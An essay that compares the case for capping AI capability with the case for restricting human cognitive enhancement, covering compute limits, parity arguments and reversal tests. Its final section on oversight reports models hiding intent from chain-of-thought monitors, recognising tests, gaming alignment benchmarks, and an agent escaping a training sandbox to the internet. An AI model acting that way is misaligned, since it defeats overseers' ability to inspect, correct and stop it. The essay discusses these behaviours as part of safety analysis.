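# Parity arguments between capping AI capability and restricting human cognitive enhancement

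## What it means to cap AI capability and to restrict cognitive enhancement

People who want to limit how capable AI systems become argue that humans might lose control of such systems, that the owners might gain too much power, that nobody can foresee all the effects, and that someone might use the systems to kill a great many people. Critics of human enhancement have said much the same about making people smarter with drugs, implants or genetic selection. A parity argument holds that anyone who accepts one of these reasons in one debate must accept it in the other or name a difference between the two cases that matters. Whether such an argument works depends partly on which rules it compares, because "capping AI" and "restricting enhancement" each cover several different rules, and some of them have no close counterpart on the other side.

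### Forms of capability cap

AI capability is what an AI system can do, as measured by tests or by the work it completes. It is separate from the system's aims, so capability alone doesn't determine whether a system behaves well. A capability cap is a rule that forbids people to build, release or use AI systems above a set level of capability, or that slows the growth of capability. The rationale is that a less capable system can do less damage, whatever its aims.

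One way to write such a rule is to limit compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, treats total training compute as a key determinant of what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than some well-known models of 2025 had already used. The main attraction of limiting compute is that a regulator can count it before a system exists. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute yields a more capable system, so the treaty would also restrict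 research into better algorithms.

A rule can instead limit the ability itself by forbidding further training or deployment of any model that passes a certain test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favours a conditional version, which would block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Such a rule targets the ability people worry about rather than a proxy for it, but somebody has to judge when a model is too dangerous. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland still wants governments to have the power to block models, but puts more hope in limits on the compute that companies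 use for AI research.

Another option is a delay, either before a company releases a model to the public or before its own staff use it. Internal use matters because AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a significantly more capable model may not help improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two proposals in the US Congress that would put such delays into law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while a discussion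 draft called the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before internal deployment too.

The SAFE AI Act draft would introduce another kind of cap by allowing CAISI, a federal AI standards body, to require companies to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Two months earlier, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) had called for a slower pace of improvement.

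Delays and rate limits slow AI development, but AI systems may still reach any level of capability eventually. Amodei prefers this to a cap, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Scher and colleagues want a cap that stays in place until developers can build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) safely, which they think could take decades. The reasons for slowing development and for capping capability may differ. Slowing development gives safety research more time to catch up, but it does little to address the objection that no mind so far above the human level should exist at all.

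### Cognitive enhancement and its methods

The widest definition of cognitive enhancement, in *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009), covers any amplification or extension of the mind's core capacities through improvements to information processing inside or outside the head. This includes schools, caffeine, the World Wide Web and academic peer review. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) is much narrower and covers only biomedical interventions that improve people beyond what restoring or sustaining health requires. This report uses the narrower sense because proposals to restrict enhancement are not aimed at schools or coffee. Cognitive enhancement here means an intervention that raises a person's mental abilities beyond what treating illness requires.

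- **Stimulant drugs.** Some healthy students take Ritalin (a treatment for attention disorder) or modafinil (a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy) to do better in exams.
- **Brain stimulation.** A device outside the skull applies magnetic pulses or a weak electric current to the brain. Researchers have tested whether this improves working memory, attention and learning, though doctors use the magnetic kind mainly to treat depression.
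- **Implants.** Surgeons place electrodes in the brain or its blood vessels and connect them to a computer. Companies such as Neuralink and Synchron develop these devices mainly for people with paralysis and other neurological conditions.
- **Embryo selection.** Prospective parents who have several embryos from in vitro fertilisation choose among them by genetic scores that predict traits. Nobody alters any DNA, so the choice can only be as good as the best embryo available.
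- **Germline editing.** A scientist changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm cell, and the resulting person can pass the change on to descendants. He Jiankui did this in China in 2018, with the aim of making children resistant to HIV.

He Jiankui's experiment had a medical purpose, but the gene he edited affects learning and memory in mice. *Beyond human limits* (Gerardi and Xinaris, 2025) raises the possibility that the edit also made the children more intelligent. This is speculation from animal work, but it shows how one edit could have a medical aim and a cognitive side effect.

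An AI system that a person consults is harder to classify. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish enhancements from tools. A calculator gives its user the right answer without improving the user's own arithmetic, and they expect that many AI advisers will likewise improve people's decisions without enhancing the people. They call the wider category "intellectual augmentation". An implant that closely connected a brain to a highly capable AI system might count as an enhancement and would also contain a system covered by a capability cap. Elon Musk has talked about something like this, but Erler and Müller note that how it would work is far from clear.

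### Where therapy ends

The definition of enhancement depends on the idea of treating illness, so any rule against enhancement will be unclear wherever that idea is unclear. A drug for attention disorder counts as treatment when a student with a diagnosis takes it, but as enhancement when a healthy roommate takes the same dose before an exam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that there are no enhancement technologies as such, only enhancing uses. Developers of even a very exotic method can nearly always point to some therapeutic use that justifies bringing it to market.

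There is no firm test for sorting the uses into treatment and enhancement. One candidate is professional convention, which counts as treatment whatever the medical profession endorses. The roommate's pill is then an enhancement only as long as doctors decline to prescribe it, and historians of medicine have found that the profession readily comes to treat new problems as medical. Another candidate is normal function. On this test, treatment returns a person to the range typical of the species, or to that person's own earlier level within it, and anything beyond that is enhancement. The roommate's pill is clearly an enhancement by this test, because the roommate's attention was normal to begin with. But vaccines also seem to count as enhancements, since they give a healthy body a resistance it would not normally have.

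A third test is whether the intervention responds to a disease. Vaccines pass, and the roommate's pill fails because it was taken without a diagnosis. But the boundaries of diagnoses change. Bostrom and Roache point out that the medical system licenses drugs only for diseases, so if many ordinary people would benefit from a drug that improves concentration, the usual way to give them access is to classify them as having an attention disorder. A rule that permits treatment and forbids enhancement would add to the pressure to classify people this way.

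Some cases count as both therapy and enhancement wherever one draws the line. Erler and Müller call them "therapeutic enhancements", and their examples include a paralysed patient who regains the use of a computer through an implant. The implant is meant to restore a normal ability, but it works by letting the patient control a device by thought, which healthy people cannot do. Hofmann (2017), in *Limits to human enhancement*, likewise finds shortcomings in the traditional ways of setting limits, whether they appeal to nature, therapy or disease.

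The patient and the roommate are still in different situations, and the Stanford entry notes that people can judge two uses of the same technology differently. But because the same technology can serve both treatment and enhancement, a regulator cannot restrict enhancement just by listing forbidden technologies. AI does not raise this problem, because there is no healthy level of capability to which a system might need restoring. Whoever writes a capability cap therefore has to choose a level without a medical standard to base it on.

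### Modest and strong enhancement

The line between therapy and enhancement is hardest to draw for small gains near the normal range. Most parity arguments are about strong enhancement, which would raise an average person to exceptional ability, a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, of 15. A gain of 30 points would take an average person to 130, a level that about one person in 44 reaches, and a gain of 50 would take them to 150, which about one in 2,300 reaches. An average person has no illness that calls for such a large gain, so strong enhancement is fairly easy to distinguish from therapy.

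Nobody can do this yet. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets a still higher bar of seven standard deviations above the mean, or about 105 IQ points. It lists drugs, magnetic stimulation and brain-computer interfaces among the methods too weak to matter for that purpose. It favours growing a baby from a cell whose genome contains a great many variants associated with high IQ. The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to give such a cell the epigenomic state (the pattern of chemical marks that controls which genes are active) needed for a healthy child to develop.

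Highly capable AI already exists, whereas strong cognitive enhancement does not. Amodei writes that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", and the caps now under discussion would bind companies with products and shareholders. A ban on strong enhancement would affect almost nobody today, and both its supporters and its opponents have to argue from imagined cases. The contrast is weaker for the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which would leave current AI systems in use and forbid superintelligence, which nobody has yet made either. A parity argument about releasing this year's models, however, compares existing products with hypothetical enhancements, so there is much more evidence about the AI side.

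### Creating, possessing and using a capacity

Both debates tend to conflate three things that a rule might forbid: creating a capacity, having it, and using it for a particular purpose.

For AI, bans on creation, possession and use are easy to tell apart. The compute ban in the draft treaty forbids creation, since it stops the training run that would produce the system. A ban on possession would require a company to delete a model it had already trained, or to hand it over. The treaty does not go that far with existing models, but it does restrict possession of hardware, since nobody could keep a large cluster of AI chips outside a monitored facility. Amodei's waiting period forbids a use. Until it ends, the company may build the model, keep it, and use it for anything except improving the capabilities of future models.

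For humans, a law against editing embryos for intelligence forbids creation and binds the scientist and the parents. An exam rule against stimulants restricts a use and binds the student only in that setting. Bostrom and Roache noted in 2009 that no such rules existed, so people who called the practice cheating were really asking for a new rule. A ban on possessing a certain level of intelligence would have to forbid a person to be that intelligent, and it is hard to see how anyone could comply without damage to their brain. Laws against holding a drug without a prescription forbid possession of the means but do not restrict the ability itself.

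The distinction between restricting creation and restricting possession or use matters because a parity argument can seem stronger than it is when it compares different acts. For example, someone might say that anyone willing to cap AI must also be willing to hold back the brightest humans. But an AI cap usually forbids creation, while holding back people who already exist restricts possession or use. A ban on AI training is more like a ban on embryo editing, which many people support without wishing any harm to a child born from an edited embryo. Bostrom and Roache say they know of no public policy intended to limit or reduce cognitive capacity. That is striking evidence about possession, but it tells us less about creation, because their paper also describes a licensing system with no room for drugs whose only purpose is to improve healthy people. Whatever the intention behind it, that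 system makes new enhancements harder to create.

Even when the acts are properly matched, restricting use works differently in the two cases. A company can leave a model switched off on its servers, or run it for medical research and not for AI research. A person whose intelligence comes from an edited genome uses it in every conversation and every job. A stimulant's effects wear off, so a rule can ban it in exams without affecting the rest of a student's life, but no rule can separate a permanent enhancement from the rest of a person's life in this way. A rule against using the enhanced ability at work would in practice limit which jobs the person may hold.

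## How a parity argument works and what it can show

Suppose someone wants to cap AI because nobody can foresee what a very capable mind will do. A critic replies that nobody can foresee what a very intelligent person will do either, so the worry must count against cognitive enhancement too. Written out in full, the critic's argument looks like this:

1. Reason R justifies limiting X.
2. R applies to Y as strongly as it applies to X.
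3. There is no relevant difference between X and Y.
4. Therefore, R justifies limiting Y.

A difference is relevant if it changes whether or how strongly R applies, or if it adds a reason on one side only. A company's ability to copy a model in minutes might be relevant if R concerns how quickly harm could spread, but the fact that AI runs on chips and human thought on neurons isn't relevant by itself.

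Anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion, but someone who is sure that the conclusion is false can reject a premise instead. Logic doesn't settle which to do, so people with quite different aims can use the same argument. Some use it to extend a restriction. They argue that if unforeseeable effects are a good enough reason to ban germline editing, and the effects of training a new AI model are at least as hard to foresee, then governments should restrict the training too. Others use it to withdraw a restriction. They are convinced that it would be wrong to stop people from becoming cleverer merely because the results are hard to foresee, and infer that this can't be a good enough reason to cap AI.

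People who still want to limit X but not Y after thinking it over can learn from the argument that R was never their whole reason. Someone who would cap AI because "minds much cleverer than ours are dangerous", but would welcome a generation of much cleverer children, must be worried about cleverness combined with something else, such as unfamiliar values or the ease of copying. Exposing such hidden reasons is probably the most useful thing a parity argument can do, but someone who needs a difference between X and Y will usually find one, and it may not be their actual reason. One check is whether they accept what the new reason implies in other cases. If the ease of copying is what matters, an AI model that nobody could copy should worry them about as little as an enhanced child does.

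Premise 2 is easier to defend when R is vague. For example, "It might get out of control" describes both a model that copies itself to servers its developers can't reach and a brilliant employee who ignores instructions. These events have different remedies, and a precise statement of R may apply to only one of them.

### Why equal reasons can lead to different verdicts

Even if R applies to X and Y with the same strength, it may be right to limit only one of them. The reasons in these debates are pro tanto, meaning that each counts for something but other considerations can outweigh it. Suppose that R has a weight of 10 in both cases. The considerations against limiting X, such as the benefits people would forgo, the cost of enforcement and the freedom people would lose, have a total weight of 6. The same kinds of consideration against limiting Y add up to 15. Then a government should limit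 X but not Y, and it can do so without inconsistency.

Premise 3 is supposed to rule such cases out, but it can be read narrowly, to mean that no difference between X and Y affects R, or broadly, to mean that no difference affects any of the reasons for or against a limit. The conclusion that people should limit Y, all things considered, needs the broad reading, which is much harder to establish because it takes a full comparison of benefits, drawbacks and rights. A common mistake is to defend only the narrow reading and still draw that conclusion. The narrow reading supports only the claim that R counts against Y as much as it counts against X, so anyone who limits only X should be able to say what other reason justifies the difference.

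### A thousand people and a thousand copies

Comparing two cases with equal ability and numbers can help show which differences remain. In one case, a safe treatment raises 1,000 ordinary people to the ability of the best living scientists. In the other, a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI model with the same ability.

Someone who objects only to the ability, or to the number of minds that have it, must treat the two groups alike. Anyone who treats them differently can point to many other differences. The people grew up separately and disagree about many things, whereas the copies start out identical and share any flaw. The company owns the copies and can switch them off, but nobody owns the people, who can resign and work for someone else.

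Fixing the numbers leaves out an important difference in how easily each group can grow. There will still be about 1,000 enhanced people next year unless somebody treats more, which takes doctors and willing patients. By then the company could be running a million copies of its model if it had enough chips, and it could also have trained a better one. So judging the two groups as described isn't enough to judge any real policy.

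### Levy's parity principle

Philosophers who study the ethics of changing the brain also have a parity principle. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Neil Levy holds that an intervention in a mind, whether one's own or someone else's, should be judged by how it affects the person, and that the means used are morally irrelevant. If a pill and a memory course improve recall equally and have the same side effects, then by this principle it makes no sense to object only to the pill.

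According to Levy, Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, so the person has less control over the resulting states, which also reflect less of who the person is. A student on a course can weigh up what the teacher says and reject it, but can't respond to a pill's effects in the same way. One could reply that a loss of control is itself an effect on the person, so Levy's principle already allows for this objection. The dispute then becomes partly empirical, and it isn't obvious that Bublitz and Merkel would win it, since a pill that helps a student concentrate may give them more control over their own thinking.

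Others also give the means some weight. In an exchange that includes Bublitz's *Comment on “Do Means Matter Morally?”* (2015), the ethicists Focquaert and Schermer rank interventions by how actively the person takes part. They count cognitive behavioural therapy as more active than drugs, and drugs as potentially more active than deep brain stimulation. Danaher, by contrast, suggests in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement* that technologies that directly change how the brain processes moral information might be politically preferable to those that push people towards good behaviour with outside cues. So even people who agree that the means matter may disagree about which means are worse.

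Levy's principle has a strong and a weak version, and Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, accepts only the weak one. The strong version relies on the theory of the extended mind, in which objects outside the head can be parts of a person's mind. The standard example is Otto, who has a memory problem and uses a notebook to look up what other people would remember. Under the strong version, if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, altering it is ethically on a par with altering his brain, other things being equal.

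Heinrichs points out that this doesn't follow without a hidden premise, that everything that contributes to the workings of a mind has the same moral value. This looks false. A baseball player running to catch a ball relies on both the visual cortex and the ball's flight, but deflecting the ball only breaks the rules of the game, while interfering with the player's cortex is probably a crime. Otto's notebook matters because Otto does, and he would matter without it. Heinrichs thinks the notebook's importance also depends on how easily Otto could replace it. An irreplaceable hearing implant might deserve as much protection as a natural inner ear, but a notebook deserves less because Otto could use photos or another notebook instead.

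On the weak version, altering an external prop is as objectionable as altering the brain only to the extent that the reasons for objecting to altering the brain also apply to altering the prop. This is close to premise 2 of the general argument, and one still has to identify those reasons and compare how they apply in each case.

Applied to capability caps, Heinrichs's argument means that equal function doesn't guarantee equal moral treatment. The 1,000 copies might do everything that the 1,000 people do, but it wouldn't follow that deleting the copies is as bad as killing the people. Levy's principle only compares ways of changing a person's mind. It applies to a student choosing between a stimulant and an AI tutor, but not to a model working on its own in a data centre, which isn't a means of changing anyone's mind.

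### The reversal test

Another kind of parity argument compares two directions of change instead of two technologies. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of those with reliable service and about 58% of those with unreliable service preferred what they already had. Fewer than 6% of each group preferred what the other group had.

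The test applies to people who think that raising some parameter would have bad consequences overall. If they think that lowering it would also be bad, their view implies that the present value is a local optimum, a point from which a small step in either direction makes things worse. Most values of most parameters are not local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present value were one. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the burden of proof falls on anyone who rejects both changes. Hardly anyone thinks that the world would improve if people became slightly less intelligent, or if 1,000 of the best living scientists lost their gifts. People who also oppose small increases in intelligence therefore need to explain why the present level would be a local optimum.

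Critics can sometimes give such a reason. Bostrom and Ord think making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because people have built their houses and cars for current heights. Other critics can pass the test by accepting the reverse change. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should stay open to what they did not choose. He also seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children.

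Bostrom and Ord say the test works in principle for any continuous parameter, so one can try it on AI capability. Would it be good to make today's AI systems less capable, for example by going back to the models of three years ago? Someone who says yes passes the test without further argument, but someone who wants neither less capable nor more capable models has to explain why the capability of this year's models happens to be about right.

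With AI, though, the status quo is unclear. Average human intelligence changes slowly, but AI capability has been rising fast and will keep rising unless somebody intervenes. A cap would preserve the current level but break the current trend, so status quo bias could explain support for a cap or opposition to it. One can test opponents for this bias by taking the speed of progress as the parameter. If slowing AI down would be bad, would it be good to speed it up with subsidies or fewer safety tests? Opponents who say no are treating the present speed, which is largely a by-product of competition between companies, as roughly optimal.

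### Which answers the test allows

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to defend the present level of intelligence, one of which is that evolution may already have found the best level. They accept this kind of argument for the ratio of heart size to body size but not for intelligence, partly because food is now plentiful enough to fuel a larger brain and partly because evolution favours reproduction over wellbeing. The argument has no counterpart for AI, since no long process of selection has fitted current models to human needs.

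Transition costs are a stronger reason to limit AI capability than to limit human enhancement. If everyone became smarter, society might have to rewrite school curricula and tax codes, but Bostrom and Ord reply that this disruption would happen once, while the benefits would be permanent. If AI capability keeps rising, the disruption recurs with each generation of models, and institutions might never catch up. This is a reason to slow down or pause between steps, but a weak reason to stop permanently.

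An appeal to risk can justify more than a delay. Even if the present level isn't the best one, changing it might bring a small gain or a disaster. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because a change may also turn out better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, an early relative of modern humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen science, literature or music. Smarter people might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics.

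All of this applies to AI as well, so supporters of a cap can't rest their case on the effects being unknown. They need to argue that a catastrophe is likely enough, or bad enough, to outweigh the cures and discoveries that a cap would delay. If human extinction is a possible outcome, even a fairly low probability of it might be enough. The example of the tribe is less reassuring here, because Australopithecus is extinct.

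The remaining answer comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that we should benefit people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, the good lives new beings would have are no reason to create them. This makes little difference to the case for enhancing the 1,000 people, who existed before the treatment, unless the treatment changes them so much that they become different people. For the 1,000 copies, it means that the good lives they might have are no reason to run them, but any benefits they could bring to existing people still count.

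Bostrom and Ord also concede that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a local optimum. This helps people who want to keep today's AI systems and forbid superintelligence. They can say that more capability is good until humans lose the ability to oversee it, and bad after that, without claiming that today's models are exactly at the turning point. Opponents of strong enhancement can argue similarly, but less convincingly, because some people already have exceptional ability and we know roughly what living with them is like.

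Bostrom and Ord accept equality as a special case in which the present level really is a local optimum, because making a person of average welfare either better or worse off makes society less equal. Something similar may hold between two rival countries with equally capable AI, where a change in either country's AI would upset the balance.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to bypass arguments about costs and risks. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and it seems right to use it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than people were before the accident unless somebody intervenes. Should they put poison in the water to keep their intelligence from rising?

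Bostrom and Ord think this would be absurd. If it would be wrong to return to the old level, then the higher level must be better all things considered, including transition costs and risks. They infer that using the therapy would have been good even without the accident.

Suppose a fault spreads through the world's AI chips and makes every model less capable, and engineers make up for it with a better algorithm. Later the fault clears up, and capability is about to jump well above its old level. A supporter of a cap can say that governments should slow the chips down again. That may be a bad idea, but it isn't absurd, because slowing down a chip doesn't injure anyone, whereas poisoning the water damages people's brains.

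So the double reversal test has much less force against AI caps than against limits on enhancement. The comparison also casts some doubt on the original story. Bostrom and Ord assess only consequences and leave open whether there are other moral constraints. If part of our horror at poisoning the water comes from a rule against injuring people, that part is not evidence that higher intelligence has better consequences.

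### The four verdicts and who holds them

Someone who has weighed all this can end up limiting both technologies, neither of them, only AI or only enhancement.

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, treated robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) as a joint threat to the human species. Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. According to a report carried by the policy institute IATP, the precedent was the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons. But Kurzweil (2000), in a reply to Joy titled *Promise and Peril*, presents the danger as coming from technologies that replicate themselves. That reason fits an engineered virus or a self-copying program much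 better than a person with an enhanced memory. Joy's warning covers genetic engineering as a whole, but this reason for it may not extend to cognitive enhancement.

A religious case against both appears in the International Theological Commission's *Quo vadis, humanitas?* (2026), which Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández authorised for publication with the approval of Pope Leo XIV. The commission, a group of Catholic theologians, sees a naive and arrogant presumption in transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. It also warns that artificial general intelligence, which it describes as able to replace all the computational and operational aspects of human intelligence, could have consequences that escape human control. It connects the two by arguing that transhumanist dreams rest on the same kind of knowledge, "without a body, without limits, without ties,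 and without moral sense". This objection doesn't depend on how likely a disaster is, but it is hard to turn into a rule. The commission approves of the human desire to surpass oneself so long as nothing replaces or suppresses the human, and people will disagree about whether a particular implant does that.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) used restrictions on biology as a precedent for restricting AI. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. It argued that society had already paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and a note listed human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more dangerous) and eugenics. The list is evidence that societies can hold back from a technology,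 but it is incomplete as a parity argument because the note gives no reason that applies to all of these and to AI. Opponents of eugenics, for example, mostly object to what it does to its victims, and few fear that it will escape human control.

In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute offered a different precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference. Scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the conference prohibited some experiments and set rules for others. Asilomar is a good model for a six-month pause, while bans on human cloning look more like a permanent cap. The letter is also not evidence of what its more than 31,000 signatories think about enhancement, since the institute's staff drafted it in consultation with AI experts and without the other signatories.

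Many transhumanists oppose both limits. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply to Joy by Max More, a co-founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, dismisses global relinquishment as unrealistic. In 2000 Kurzweil called the technologies inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of relinquishment. In *Statement from Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil (2023) gave three reasons for not signing the pause letter: "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague, companies and countries that paused might fall far behind those that didn't, and AI promised great benefits in medicine, education and energy. The Future of Life Institute had already responded to the vagueness objection by suggesting a limit on training compute.

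Kurzweil's points about inevitability and competition concern whether a limit would work, and someone who accepts them could still agree that the technologies are dangerous. Other opponents of limits give different reasons. *Transhumanism and AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes transhumanists who admit that the risk to humanity is high but think it worth taking. They accept R and say that the benefits outweigh it. The essay also describes a more radical group who regard the replacement of humans by machines as part of the natural order, and so don't see it as a reason for a limit. The economist Robin Hanson likens fear of AI with strange values to fear of our own descendants.

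Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want the world to stop building superintelligence but see promise in making humans smarter, so they would limit only AI. They therefore need a relevant difference between a very capable machine and a very capable human. Bostrom and Ord support this view of enhancement, at least as far as consequences go, but in their paper they take no position on AI caps.

Few people defend limiting only enhancement as a matter of principle, although it is close to the situation the pause letter described in 2023, when society had held back from germline modification and AI companies were racing ahead. One argument for it is that a child can't consent to having an edited genome, can't undo the edit and may pass it on, whereas a company can withdraw a faulty model. This assumes that people would notice the fault in time and that the model could not stop them from switching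 it off.

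## Control: inspecting, correcting and stopping a more capable mind

Many people who want to cap AI capability argue that nobody should make a mind too capable for its overseers to inspect, correct and stop. Inspecting a mind means finding out what it is doing and why. Correcting it means changing aims or habits that turn out to be harmful, and stopping it means ending its activity before it does serious damage. Overseers who can do all three can tolerate some mistakes in building the mind, because they will get a chance to fix them.

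AI companies have begun to adopt versions of the argument. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company also wants to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The first check would be how well people can monitor a model. The limits would change as confidence in safety improves and human capabilities grow.

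The argument from control limits how capable an AI may be relative to its overseers, so people could meet the limit by making the overseers smarter as well as by holding back AI. But enhanced overseers would be more capable minds themselves, and the same argument would count against creating them unless ordinary people could inspect, correct and stop them.

### Why enhanced people might be harder to control than AI

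There is a serious case that greatly enhanced humans would be even harder than AI for ordinary people to inspect, correct and stop. On this view, if engineers can't achieve alignment (a match between what an agent aims at and what those affected would accept) in systems they designed themselves, they have even less hope of achieving it in a generation of engineered geniuses. The case rests on six comparisons. It concerns genetic selection and editing that would take people far beyond any living human, but most of the comparisons apply to smaller gains too.

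AI developers know their systems' learning algorithms in more detail than anyone knows the brain's. They write the algorithm, choose the training data and set the rewards, and they can train many variants to see what each choice does. A scientist who controlled only a child's genome would also have to predict how genes shape character, using studies of a population in which almost nobody has a genome as extreme as the child's, and would need about 20 years to check the prediction.

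But we can know how a system learned without knowing what it learned. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, used to aim for a full understanding of their mechanisms but now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. The position is almost the reverse with people, because we understand little of the mechanism but have a very long record of how they turn out. That record is useful for predicting what an average person whose IQ was raised to 140 would be like,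 but much less useful for someone far above the human range.

AI's bigger advantage is that it is easier to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a chain of thought that overseers can read. Overseers can also try to decode a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network, without the model detecting it. Reading a person's thoughts takes a scanner or an electrode cap, which the person will notice, and current methods recover only fragments such as single words or images.

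This advantage seems to be shrinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. What a model writes may also be misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes OpenAI's earlier finding that chain-of-thought monitoring can cause a model to hide its intent. For example, if developers penalise a model for reasoning that the monitor flags, the model may learn not to write that reasoning down.

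If models' written reasoning keeps becoming less informative as they improve, overseers will lose this way of inspecting them when the control argument most depends on it. Tools that read activations could fill the gap, and Anthropic already builds monitors on them, but Lindsey says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Developers also control almost everything a model encounters in training, and they can keep it in a simulated world. Children, by contrast, find their own books and friends, and sometimes learn the opposite of what a teacher intended. But a simulated world only helps if the model behaves there as it would outside, and if it stays there. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) reports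 that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain it.

A company can pause a model or return it to last month's state, which nobody can do with a brain. It can also run several copies from the same saved point and train each one differently. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that also stops output if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time before somebody decides to intervene, so they can't be compared directly with the 2.5 hours that the agent ran. OpenAI aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to The Next Web, so noticing a problem could take about 50 times as long as stopping the model.

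Control Room covers OpenAI's research infrastructure, so it couldn't stop a copy of a model that had reached someone else's computers. Going back to an earlier version of a model also doesn't undo harm the later version did, such as stealing data or attacking a hospital's network.

Correcting a model by editing it directly raises a different difficulty. Developers can keep training a model until it stops behaving in some unwanted way, and can sometimes alter a particular concept inside it. Drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain's reward system are much cruder ways to change a person. But a model that has stopped misbehaving in tests may have lost the bad aim or may have learned to conceal it, and developers can't find out which by training it further against the same tests. Cotra similarly worries that training may have taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies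 publish. People can also fake reform to get parole, but parole isn't considered a way of editing their minds.

Because a model can be copied, a company needs to get only one right, whereas each enhanced person would have to turn out well separately. If each of the 1,000 people has an independent 1% chance of turning out dangerous, we should expect about ten dangerous people, and the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000. If the model also has a 1% chance of turning out dangerous, there is a 99% chance that none of its 1,000 copies is dangerous and a 1% chance that they all are.

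Which group is safer depends on the threat. If a single dangerous genius can cause a catastrophe, the copies are much safer. If a catastrophe takes hundreds of dangerous geniuses acting together, the people are safer, because about 990 of them could oppose the ten dangerous ones.

### How much the controls contribute to safety

People overseeing AI have better tools than anyone would have for overseeing enhanced humans, but those tools may still be inadequate. Anthropic has argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and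 less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

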